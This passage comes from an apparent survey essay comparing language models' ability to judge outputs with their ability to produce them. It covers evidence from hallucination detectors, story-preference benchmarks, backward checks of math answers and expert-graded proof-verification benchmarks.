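The results also depend on people's ratings, and people missed many flaws. Saunders and colleagues had labellers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, then had other reviewers look for faults. The reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time when they also saw eight critiques by a model. The people who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the criticisms made with this help valid, about the same as without it (73%), so the reviewers were not simply accepting every critique.

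Labellers reviewing ordinary model-written summaries found something to criticize in 54% of cases without help and 78% with help. Help also lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. If a judging model overlooks the same flaws as the people who rate its choices, its measured lead over the writer will be too large. The 2022 result is therefore only moderate evidence against the cost account, which predicted a small or negative gap for summaries.

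### Detecting unsupported claims

Later studies mostly set omissions aside and tested whether models could detect unsupported claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) combined several existing datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact and introduced a 770-million-parameter detector that matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. The researchers trained the detector on realistic factual errors that they had generated with GPT-4.

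Si and colleagues used a similar approach to train a detector, FaithLens. They had a reasoning model explain its verdicts on claims, kept about 28,000 of the best examples, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and explanations that helped another model reach the right verdict. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of cases found, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims. Each is an average over LLM-AggreFact and a benchmark of claims that require combining several facts.

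| Detector | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B before this training | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 76.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but its 30-point improvement over the untrained model strongly supports the exposure account. A model 50 times larger from the same family, without this training, scored about ten points lower than FaithLens. Si and colleagues did not test whether FaithLens also writes more faithful summaries, so its writing may have improved along with its judging.

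Splitting the work into smaller comparisons helped little. When Si and colleagues broke each claim into separate facts before checking it, GPT-4o's score rose by half a point and GPT-5.2's fell slightly. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 76.6% with whole summaries and 73.0% with lists of claims, though the prompts also differed. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents found by a search.) Some claims depend on several sentences of the source, and a claim can lose its meaning when separated from the rest of the summary.

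### The same models as writers and detectors

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tested GPT-5 both at writing summaries and at detecting unfaithful sentences in them. They labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 detected 71% of the unfaithful sentences in the whole collection, with a balanced accuracy of 82.5%.

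GPT-5's writing and judging scores are not directly comparable, so they do not show that it writes better than it judges. A detector that accepted every sentence GPT-5 wrote would be right about 94% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. A fairer comparison is how much GPT-5's verdicts would improve its own writing. Its scores imply that it accepts 29% of unfaithful sentences and rejects 6% of faithful ones. About 16% of its own sentences were too unclear to classify, and about 7% of the rest were unfaithful. If GPT-5 judged the classifiable sentences with the same error rates, removing the ones it rejected would reduce the unfaithful share from 7% to about 2%, but about half of the removed sentences would be faithful.

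This estimate is probably optimistic, because most of the errors in the test came from other models, and GPT-5 may be worse at noticing its own. Deleting a sentence can also remove important information. If a detector deleted the first sentence of the Mill Bridge summary because it mentioned the floods, readers wouldn't learn that the bridge was closed.

Tamber and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison for four other models. The writing column in the table shows how often FaithJudge, an automatic judge described below, detected hallucinations in each model's output, as reported in their *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The other columns show each model's balanced accuracy at detecting unfaithful summaries with one of the prompts they tested. FaithBench is the hardest of their four datasets.

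| Model | Hallucination rate as writer | Detection on FaithBench | Detection, average of four datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.5% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% | 66.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% | 55.2% | 67.4% |

Qwen, the model that hallucinated most, was also the worst at detecting hallucinations, as the solving account predicts. But with another prompt, its average detection score rose to 75.3%, close to those of the other three models. Four models are too few to show a relation that a change of prompt can largely remove.

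Hallucination rates also depend on whether researchers count unfaithful sentences or unfaithful summaries. The summaries Ding and colleagues studied averaged five sentences. If 6% of sentences were unfaithful and errors were independent, 27% of summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence.

The choice of texts and detector matters even more. On Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* in August 2025, o3-mini with high reasoning had a hallucination rate of 0.8%, compared with 12.5% according to FaithJudge. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, replaced the leaderboard in late 2025 with a harder one containing over 7,700 articles. On the new leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a rate of 3.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 13.6%, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

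A detector's own mistakes distort these rates. If h is the true share of unfaithful summaries, A the detector's false acceptance rate and R its false rejection rate, then:

measured rate = h(1 − A) + (1 − h)R

On FaithBench, FaithJudge accepted 18.7% of clearly unfaithful summaries and rejected 13.3% of faithful ones. At those error rates, a model that never hallucinated would have a measured hallucination rate of 13.3%. FaithJudge must reject fewer faithful outputs on its leaderboard, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's measured rate there was 6.3%, but FaithJudge's errors could still explain differences of a few points between models.

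This makes it hard to interpret the poor results of reasoning models on Vectara's new leaderboard. Reasoning made DeepSeek-V3.2 better at detecting hallucinations, so one might expect it to help models avoid them too. Reasoning models may add more inferences of their own, which Vectara's instructions forbid. But on FaithJudge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4o (9.8% against 15.9%), so the evidence does not show that reasoning makes summaries less faithful.

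### Better writers and subtler errors

As in mathematics, errors can become harder to detect as writers improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors is subtle. Suppose a detector catches 90% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. If a weak writer makes 20 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones, the detector catches an average of 20 of the 25, or 80%. If a better writer makes 2 obvious errors and 4 subtle ones, the detector catches an average of 3.4 of the 6, or 57%.

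A summary can contain a subtle error even when every detail comes from the source. One article in Ding and colleagues' collection reported that golfers had scored five holes-in-one in a day, equalling a record from 2002. The summary said that Camilo Villegas had tied the record by scoring two of them. Villegas, the two holes-in-one and the record all appear in the article, so a detector that looks for matching names and phrases will miss the error unless it also works out which record the article meant.

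In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found signs that stronger models' summaries are harder to critique. Labellers found faults in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in less than 70% of the strongest models'. Even among summaries in which people had found a fault, those by stronger models were harder for a given model to critique. But stronger models were also better at critiquing, so they still critiqued their own summaries more successfully than weaker models critiqued theirs.

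Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on summaries by successive generations of models. The figures are balanced accuracy:

| Detector | AggreFact (T5, BART and PEGASUS, before ChatGPT) | RAGTruth (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral) | FaithBench (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore, 355 million parameters | 72.7% | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
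| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 82.1% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

AlignScore did little better than guessing on summaries by large language models, while GPT-4o did as well on RAGTruth as on the older summaries. All four detectors did much worse on FaithBench, but only partly because its summaries are better written. FaithBench chose its 75 articles because existing detectors, including GPT-4o, often disagreed about summaries of them. The drop therefore overstates how much harder detection has become on ordinary summaries.

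Detectors judged the same difficult summaries much more accurately when they had human-annotated examples. Before a model judges a summary, FaithJudge shows it nine others of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. Only 34% of the 599 summaries that people had clearly labelled were faithful, compared with 70% of those o3-mini accepted with the examples. The examples probably show the judge some of the errors to look for, because models summarizing the same article may make similar mistakes.

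### When people disagree about the source

Some of a detector's apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as faithful. In the article about the holes-in-one, Jack Nicklaus "collected his sixth" green jacket, and a summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. The claim is true, but only a reader who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket can confirm it from the article. Ding and colleagues placed about 9% of all sentences in this category and left them out when calculating balanced accuracy. GPT-5 usually misclassified these sentences as faithful.

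Si and colleagues used corrected versions of their benchmarks because *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had wrong labels. Such examples can change which detector ranks highest. Leading models scored below smaller models on the ambiguous examples, which probably reflects the quality of the labels more than that of the detectors.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the benchmark's label. Two of the researchers reviewed each case and sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. They saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them.

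The reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both had flagged a hallucination that the original label did not recognize, but in only 27 of the 40 where both had found nothing wrong. Confirming one unsupported claim is much quicker than confirming that a summary has none.

The reviewers initially agreed in 88% of the disputed cases on one dataset and 83% on the other. Agreement was lower in Saunders and colleagues' study, where people compared the overall quality of two summaries, including what each one left out. Two labellers preferred the same summary about 75% of the time.

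That limits how well any judge can appear to do. Suppose most readers prefer one of two texts, and each labeller independently chooses it with probability q. Two labellers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

For two labellers to agree 75% of the time, each must choose the majority's preference about 85% of the time. A judge that always identified the majority's preference would then agree with a single labeller only about 85% of the time. Averaging several people's ratings would raise this limit if their differences were random errors, but not if they wanted different things from the text.

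### Stories and style

A judge has no source to check a story against, so researchers test whether it can predict which of two stories readers prefer. Such tests could reveal what Davidson and colleagues call an aesthetic gap, the ability to recognize good writing without being able to produce it. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, each labelled with the story people preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the preferred story 73% of the time, more often than any other general-purpose model tested.

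They also trained reward models on 43,827 other pairs. One kind gave each story a score, s, such that the predicted chance of readers preferring story A to story B was

1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

The other kind judged the pair by generating text. Both kinds reached 78%, so learning from readers' choices helped, as the exposure account predicts. As with FaithLens, judging better does not imply that the trained models could write better stories.

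These scores understate Claude's accuracy if much of the disagreement comes from inconsistent readers. If the Reddit labels were as noisy as one labeller's comparison of two summaries, 73% agreement would mean that Claude identified the majority's preference about 83% of the time, and 78% would mean about 90%. The Reddit labels combine many readers' opinions, so they are probably less noisy, and the true figures are probably lower than 83% and 90%.

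Predicting readers' choices can improve a model's writing if the model drafts several stories and keeps the one it ranks highest. On the best-of-2 scale from the 2022 study, where a single draft scores 50%, a judge that picks the better draft with probability a scores

25% + a/2

A judge that judges 73% of pairs correctly would score 61.5%, and one that judges 78% correctly would score 64%. These are probably upper estimates, because two drafts by one model are likely to be more alike than two stories by different people on Reddit. The model may also be biased toward its own writing habits. If it overuses a certain kind of ending, it could select the draft that uses that ending most.

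Judges may also favor a story because of its position in the pair. *EnGRICH* (2026), which tests newer judges on LitBench, therefore presents every pair in both orders and averages the results, so a judge that always chose the first story would score 50%. Averaging controls for position but not for features of the stories, such as length or polished sentences.

A high score on LitBench might mean that a model can tell when a plot holds together or a character's choice is convincing. It might instead mean that the model responds to the same surface features as readers do. If readers usually prefer longer stories with vivid openings, a judge can predict many of their choices without following the plot. Saunders and colleagues raise the same problem when they suggest that a judge might rely on a labeller's style.

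Fein and colleagues provide some evidence that their reward models did not merely learn the habits of writers on Reddit. In an online study, people's preferences among new stories written by language models were consistent with the reward models' rankings. But the people and the reward models could both have liked the same surface features of those stories. A stricter test would have an editor polish the prose of a weak story without repairing its plot. If readers still preferred the stronger story but a reward model switched to the polished one, the reward model had been relying on style.

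Readers can also have different tastes without any of them being wrong. If half prefer plain prose and half prefer ornate prose, no single ranking of two stories that differ only in style will agree with a randomly chosen reader more than half the time. A judge that is told which reader it is choosing for could do much better. Saunders and colleagues suggest that critiques could help, because readers could decide which criticisms matter to them.

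## Checking mathematical answers by working backwards

Unlike a story, a mathematical answer can often be checked by putting it back into the question and seeing whether the numbers agree. To test whether x = 3 solves x³ + x = 30, a model replaces x with 3 and gets 27 + 3 = 30. To test whether 1,001 divided by 7 is 143, it multiplies 143 by 7 and gets 1,001. In a word problem, it can hide one of the numbers, assume that the proposed answer is right, and work out the hidden number. If the result differs from the original number, there is a mistake in either the answer or the check.

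### One wrong answer caught, another missed

Suppose the task is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Working forwards, n + (n + 2) + (n + 4) = 69, so 3n = 63 and n = 21. A tempting mistake is to divide 69 by 3 and answer 23, which is the middle number. To check 23, a judge hides the 69 and adds 23, 25 and 27. The total is 75, not 69, so 23 is wrong.

This problem comes from *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave the answer 23 in 24 of its 40 attempts and 21 in the other 16, so a majority vote would have chosen 23, which is wrong. When the model worked backwards, all ten attempts starting from 21 recovered the 69 in the problem, while all ten starting from 23 gave 75.

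The backward check failed on another problem, in which Joan finds 15 dimes in her jacket and 4 in her shorts, and the question is how much money she found. The expected answer was 1.9 dollars, but the model sometimes answered 190. When the 4 is hidden, a judge that reads 190 as cents works out that Joan had 19 dimes and recovers the 4. The check scored 190 slightly higher than 1.9.

A misreading can go undetected in the same way. Suppose a judge checks the six-dollar answer to the babysitting problem by hiding the hourly rate and solving for it. If the judge also treats 50 minutes as half an hour, it calculates 6 / 0.5 = 12, which matches the rate in the question.

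### Three early methods

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model sample five answers to each question. The model rewrote each answer as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam", and added it to the facts in the question. The researchers then replaced each number in the question with X in turn and asked the model for X ten times. An answer scored a point each time the model recovered the original number, and the researchers selected the answer with the most points.

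Checking answers by working backwards raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 60.8% with a single answer to 65.1%, but the method uses many more samples. When Weng and colleagues started from a majority vote and used the check to choose between the two most common answers, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%.

Jiang and colleagues dropped the rewriting step, which sometimes introduced mistakes. They kept the question's wording, replaced a number with x, and added a sentence that gave the proposed answer and asked for x. For each candidate answer, they then combined its share of the forward votes with its share of all successful recoveries of x.

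score = √(share of votes × share of recoveries)

In the dimes problem, 1.9 had 70% of the votes and 43% of the recoveries, for a score of 0.55. The wrong answer scored √(0.30 × 0.57), or 0.41, so the votes corrected the backward check. These are the average accuracies on six sets of mathematics problems, in percent:

| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote | Backward check alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
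| text-davinci-003 | 76.6 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.7 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.4 |

The gain over voting shrank from 2.1 points to 0.3 as the models improved. Checking also could not fix many of the remaining errors, because no attempt had produced the correct answer. With a different prompt, this was true of 211 of the 505 questions on which majority voting by GPT-3.5 Turbo failed. Adding the backward check reduced the other 294 failures to 240.

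In *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) hid only one number, from the sentence closest in meaning to the question. If the model recovered it, they accepted the answer. If not, they asked the question again, adding that the answer was probably not one of those already rejected. They allowed up to three rounds.

Checking answers this way raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy over ordinary step-by-step answers from 78.6% to 87.1% on GSM8K, from 37.9% to 41.5% on MATH, and from 51.3% to 65.2% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The average gain was 8.7 points. Wu and colleagues report a headline gain of 14.1 points, but that is over an earlier self-correction method that did worse than no correction.

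The retries probably account for much of the large gain on AQuA, since each rejected option leaves fewer to choose from. Jiang and colleagues' backward check improved on a majority vote by at most 0.4 points on the same dataset.

### Recovering a hidden number is hard

These methods assume that a model can recover the hidden number when the answer is right. In *Fill in the Blank*, Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving models the correct answer and a question with one number missing. GPT-4 solved 92.8% of GSM8K questions forwards but recovered only 38.6% of the missing numbers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 58.4% and 10.8%.

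A judge that required a match would therefore have rejected most correct answers. Ranking several candidates is less strict, because the correct one only needs more matches than the others. Jiang and colleagues found that models recovered hidden numbers about twice as often from correct candidates as from wrong ones.

Some of the difficulty came from the wording. When Deb and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase the problem as a search for x, its success rate rose from 10.8% to 36.1%. Having it also write a program that called an equation solver raised this to 48.7%. They also checked recovered numbers by solving the original problem forwards, the reverse of the usual check.

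Lack of practice may explain much of the rest, since schoolbooks mostly ask for the final quantity. *MetaMath* (2023) reports that 7-billion-parameter models struggled with backward questions, and that including such questions in training helped considerably. Like the facts that models could recall in only one direction, this supports the view that models struggle with what they rarely saw in training.

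### Backward checks on newer models

Zhang, Xiong and Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Loop of Thought*, split problems into smaller ones and checked those by working backwards. Averaged over six benchmarks, this method scored 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than a majority vote of five answers with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, the hardest of the six, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.4 points. However, these models date from 2023 and 2024.

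*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test for newer models, using 170 competition problems and seven combinations of model and reasoning mode. The backward check tested an answer against the conditions in the question, and the forward check went through the solution step by step. When a check failed, the model could revise its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

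| Model | First answer | Backward checks | Forward checks | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all seven | 45.6 | 54.4 | 61.4 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, without extended reasoning | 22.9 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without extended reasoning | 44.1 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with extended reasoning | 88.8 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 88.8 |

Backward checks still helped most models, but they did almost nothing for the strongest. DeepSeek V4 Flash with extended reasoning got 19 problems wrong, all from one Olympiad-level set, and backward checks reduced this to 18. Turning on extended reasoning had raised the same model's accuracy from 44.1% to 88.8%, far more than both checks together did. Extended reasoning probably also used far fewer tokens than the checks and corrections, which used about half a million per problem.

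Working backwards accounts for only part of the gains. Both checks could call an algebra program and a constraint solver, so a backward check might succeed because a program did the calculation. The forward check raised GPT-5.4 mini well above the 50.6% it scored with low-effort reasoning, which suggests that the model largely solved the problems again with better tools.

### When an inverse check helps

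Checking an answer by working backwards is most useful when the backward step is easier than the original step, depends closely on the answer, and fails for different reasons. Arithmetic operations differ a good deal in these ways.

| Task | Inverse check | Compared with the original step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split 8,051 into 83 × 97 | multiply 83 by 97 | much easier |
| Multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051 | divide 8,051 by 83 | usually harder |
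| Add 4,738 and 2,695 to get 7,433 | subtract 2,695 from 7,433 | about the same |
| Count the ways to choose 2 of 5 friends | hide the 5 and recover it from 10 | harder, and needs the same formula |

Working backwards helps most with factoring, because one multiplication checks an answer that would take a search to find. Checking a sum by subtraction saves no work, but it may still catch a slip because the digits and carries are different. Comparing remainders after dividing by nine is a quicker but partial check on multiplication. It catches many errors but not swapped digits, so it would accept 8,015 for 83 × 97, which is 8,051. Freivalds' shortcut for checking matrix products also saves work by testing less than the whole result.

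Working backwards helps least with counting problems. There are 10 ways to choose two of five friends, but someone who counts each pair twice will answer 20. A judge can check that answer by solving for the number of friends, x. The correct equation, x(x − 1)/2 = 20, has no whole-number solution, which exposes the error. But a judge that also counts each pair twice solves x(x − 1) = 20, gets x = 5, and accepts the answer.

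The hidden number must also affect the answer. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana works on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, but the question asks only for her weekend earnings, so her Friday hours can't be recovered from the answer. Rounding causes a milder version of the problem. A group of 180 pupils needs four 50-seat buses, but so does any group of 151 to 200. A judge that requires recovering exactly 180 will reject the correct answer.

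Mistakes shared by the generator and the judge can matter more than the difficulty of the check. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and a backward check accepts 64 of those 80. If the 20 wrong answers all contain calculation errors and the check catches 90% of these, it accepts 2 wrong answers, and 97% of the accepted answers are correct. If 10 of the wrong answers instead come from misreadings of the problem that the judge repeats, the check accepts those 10 and one of the others, and only 85% of the accepted answers are correct.

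### False solutions and missing solutions

Dividing both sides of x² = 2x by x gives x = 2. Substitution confirms this solution, since both sides equal 4. But x = 0 is also a solution, which the division removed, and substituting 2 does not reveal that it is missing.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, describes a real case with the same pair of solutions. A model proposed 2 when the full answer was 0 and 2, and the substitution check passed. Yin separates two guarantees. If C is the set of proposed solutions:

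- *correctness* means that every member of C satisfies the condition
- *completeness* means that everything satisfying the condition is in C

Substitution can show that each proposed solution is correct, but not that the list is complete. Trying more values does not prove completeness, because a missing solution may lie between them. Yin recommends having an algebra program find the whole solution set and compare it with the proposed one. This is reliable when the program can fully solve that type of equation and has been given the right equation. But the program then has to solve the problem again, and the main advantage of working backwards is avoiding that work.

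Sometimes a theorem makes it easy to show that a list of solutions is complete. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so once substitution has confirmed 0 and 2, there are no others to find. Many counting and optimization problems have no such limit, and showing that nothing is missing can then require a search, as the explanation based on computational effort implies.

Yin also built a pipeline in which a model split each problem into parts, a program checked the parts, and the model combined the results. The pipeline solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same model working alone solved all 20 every time. The checking program had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model often gave it the wrong subproblem, so the program could confirm an answer to the wrong question.

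The baseline score was already perfect, so checking could not improve it, though it might still help on harder problems. Yin tested only one family of models on a small set of problems, and the pipeline changed how the model solved the problems as well as how it checked them. A fairer test would keep the model's original solution unchanged and check it afterwards.

### Checking equations as the model writes them

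In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), a program, rather than the model, chooses what to check. While the model reasons, the program picks out equations from its text and evaluates both sides at sample values. Suppose the model writes (a + b)² = a² + b². With a = 1 and b = 2, the left side is 9 and the right side is 5. The program stops the model, deletes anything written after the faulty line, adds a short note that the two sides differ, and lets the model continue.

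The researchers tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, running each problem five times:

| Model | Without checks | With checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |

The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text, and each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on answers in which the program flagged an equation, and hardly changed on the rest. For Qwen3-30B, most of the gain came from problems it solved in some attempts but not others. This suggests that the checks mainly helped the model carry out methods it had already learned.

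The program does not use the question, so it misses misread questions, poor strategies and correct algebra based on a false assumption. It would also miss the lost solution above, because it skips lines that only assign a value, such as x = 2. It could also flag a correct equation as an error. For example, x² = 2x is a condition to solve, but a program that treated it as an identity would find that it fails for most values of x. Elimelech and colleagues use filters to exclude many such equations.

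### Substituting back or solving again

Reasoning models often check their work without being told to, but it is unclear how often they do so by working backwards. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) puts sentences such as "Let me double-check" in their own category. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) classifies a step as verification if it compares a computed result with a known condition. Counting such steps would not show how often models work backwards, because a model can write "let me double-check" before substituting its answer back into the problem or before solving the whole problem again. The judges that Sun and colleagues studied often solved the problem again.

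Equations with a planted solution could separate the two habits. For example, x = 7 solves

x⁵ − 7x⁴ + x² − 6x − 7 = 0.

Confirming that 7 solves an equation can take only a few multiplications, even when finding every solution takes much more work. Researchers could ask a model whether 7 is a solution, then repeat the test with equations that are harder to solve but equally easy to check. A model that substitutes the proposed answer into the equation would write about the same amount each time, while one that solves the equation from scratch would write more as the equations got harder.

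## Judging written proofs

A proof problem usually states the conclusion already, and the judge has to decide whether the argument establishes it. The judge can't check a proof by substituting a number back into the question. A reader can often check whether one line follows from earlier ones without knowing how to find the proof. But one false step can invalidate the whole proof, and the judge can't check an argument that the writer left out.

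### A true claim with a bad proof

Take the claim that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd whole number n, and this short proof:

1. n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1).
2. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so the product is divisible by 4.
3. Of three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and one is divisible by 3, so the product is divisible by 6.
4. A number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24.
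5. Therefore n³ − n is divisible by 24.

The claim is true, so testing it on examples does not expose the fault in the proof. The values 3, 5 and 7 give 24, 120 and 336, which are all multiples of 24. The fault is in step 4, because a number divisible by both 4 and 6 is not always divisible by 24, and 12 is a counterexample. A judge can find the fault by reading only that step and testing it on small numbers.

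Suppose the writer argues differently. If n is one more than a multiple of 4, then n − 1 is divisible by 4 and n + 1 by 2, so the product is divisible by 8. It is also divisible by 3, and therefore by 24. Each step is true, but the argument covers only half of the odd numbers, leaving out those such as 3, 7 and 11. A judge has to compare the cases in the proof with the cases in the claim to notice the gap. The missing case has a similar proof, so a judge could easily fill it in without realizing that the writer had left it out.

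Language-model judges also accept proof steps that omit a needed rule. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution derived "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal checking program rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it.

### Olympiad solutions, step by step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Experts then labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. This took an average of 90 minutes per solution, not counting review. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. When a proof left out a case, they marked the step that drew the conclusion as wrong.

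The experts labelled 58% of the steps as correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

The researchers then tested 29 judges on these steps. In the table, a solution counts as accepted if the judge accepts every step. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Accepted solutions that are correct |
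| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% | 6% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 81% | 9% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 98% | 41% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 98% | 84% | 24% |

GPT-5 accepted 21% of wrong steps but only 6% of flawed solutions, partly because a judge needs to catch just one wrong step to reject a solution. When asked for the first wrong step, it named the right one in only 63% of flawed solutions.

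Weaker judges accepted nearly everything, including proofs with obvious omissions. Claude Sonnet 4 split one proof into cases and dealt with only one of them, and a 36-billion-parameter judge from ByteDance accepted the step. It also accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro established an equation at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere.

More reasoning before the verdict helped. When the researchers raised gpt-oss-20B's reasoning setting from low to high, its score rose from 60 to 71 on a scale that combines accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps. A majority vote of up to 16 low-effort verdicts brought almost no improvement.

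### Judging their own steps

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions judge their own work. For nearly every problem, a model correctly judged a larger share of the steps than it had correctly written. They conclude that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating it.

This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the two rates measure different things. Let s be the share of steps that are correct, A the judge's false acceptance rate and R its false rejection rate. Then:

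share judged correctly − share written correctly = (1 − s)(1 − A) − sR

A judge that accepts every step has A = 1 and R = 0, so the difference is zero and it scores the same as the writer. It scores higher if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 90% of wrong steps, yet it judged 61% of all steps in the benchmark correctly, compared with the 58% of steps that were correct. When most steps in a solution are wrong, even a coin toss would usually judge more steps correctly than the writer got right.

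The rule about earlier errors makes the comparison even less reliable. If step 3 is wrong and steps 4 to 9 depend on it, a judge that catches that one error can reject all seven steps and get credit for seven correct verdicts.

Filtering is a better measure of what the judge adds. Keeping only the solutions that GPT-5 accepted would raise the share of correct ones from 21% to 78%, a verifier gain of 57 points. This is strong evidence that a good judge can improve a set of proofs, but the set includes solutions by all three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. Those errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch, so they may have been subtler.

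### Grading without a reference solution

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google, 2025) tested whether judges could assign grades in addition to finding errors. It introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The judges saw only the problem and the solution, and chose from four grades: "correct", "almost", "partial" and "incorrect". The grades were about equally common, so guessing would score about 25%.

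The researchers had also tested the same models at writing proofs for the same set of problems:

| Model | Points for its own proofs | Grades matching the experts' | Average grading error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think, olympiad version | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |

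The best proof writer earned more than three times as many points as o3, but the two were about equally good at grading. If judges graded mainly by solving the problem first, the gap in grading should have been much wider. However, the sample was only five models, and the Gemini judges may have found errors in the solutions harder to notice because Google's internal models wrote them.

Luong and colleagues also report a much stronger result for an automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores correlated at 0.93 with the experts' on the harder problems. However, this grader had a reference solution and grading guidelines, and the correlation was calculated from each model's average score over 30 problems. Averaging 30 grades shrinks independent random errors by a factor of about 5.5, so a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on a single proof.

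Language models also misjudge university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges marking rubrics refined by experts and compared their verdicts with those of human experts on proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Based on GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates, keeping only the proofs it passed would raise the share that the experts passed from 67.7% to about 83%.

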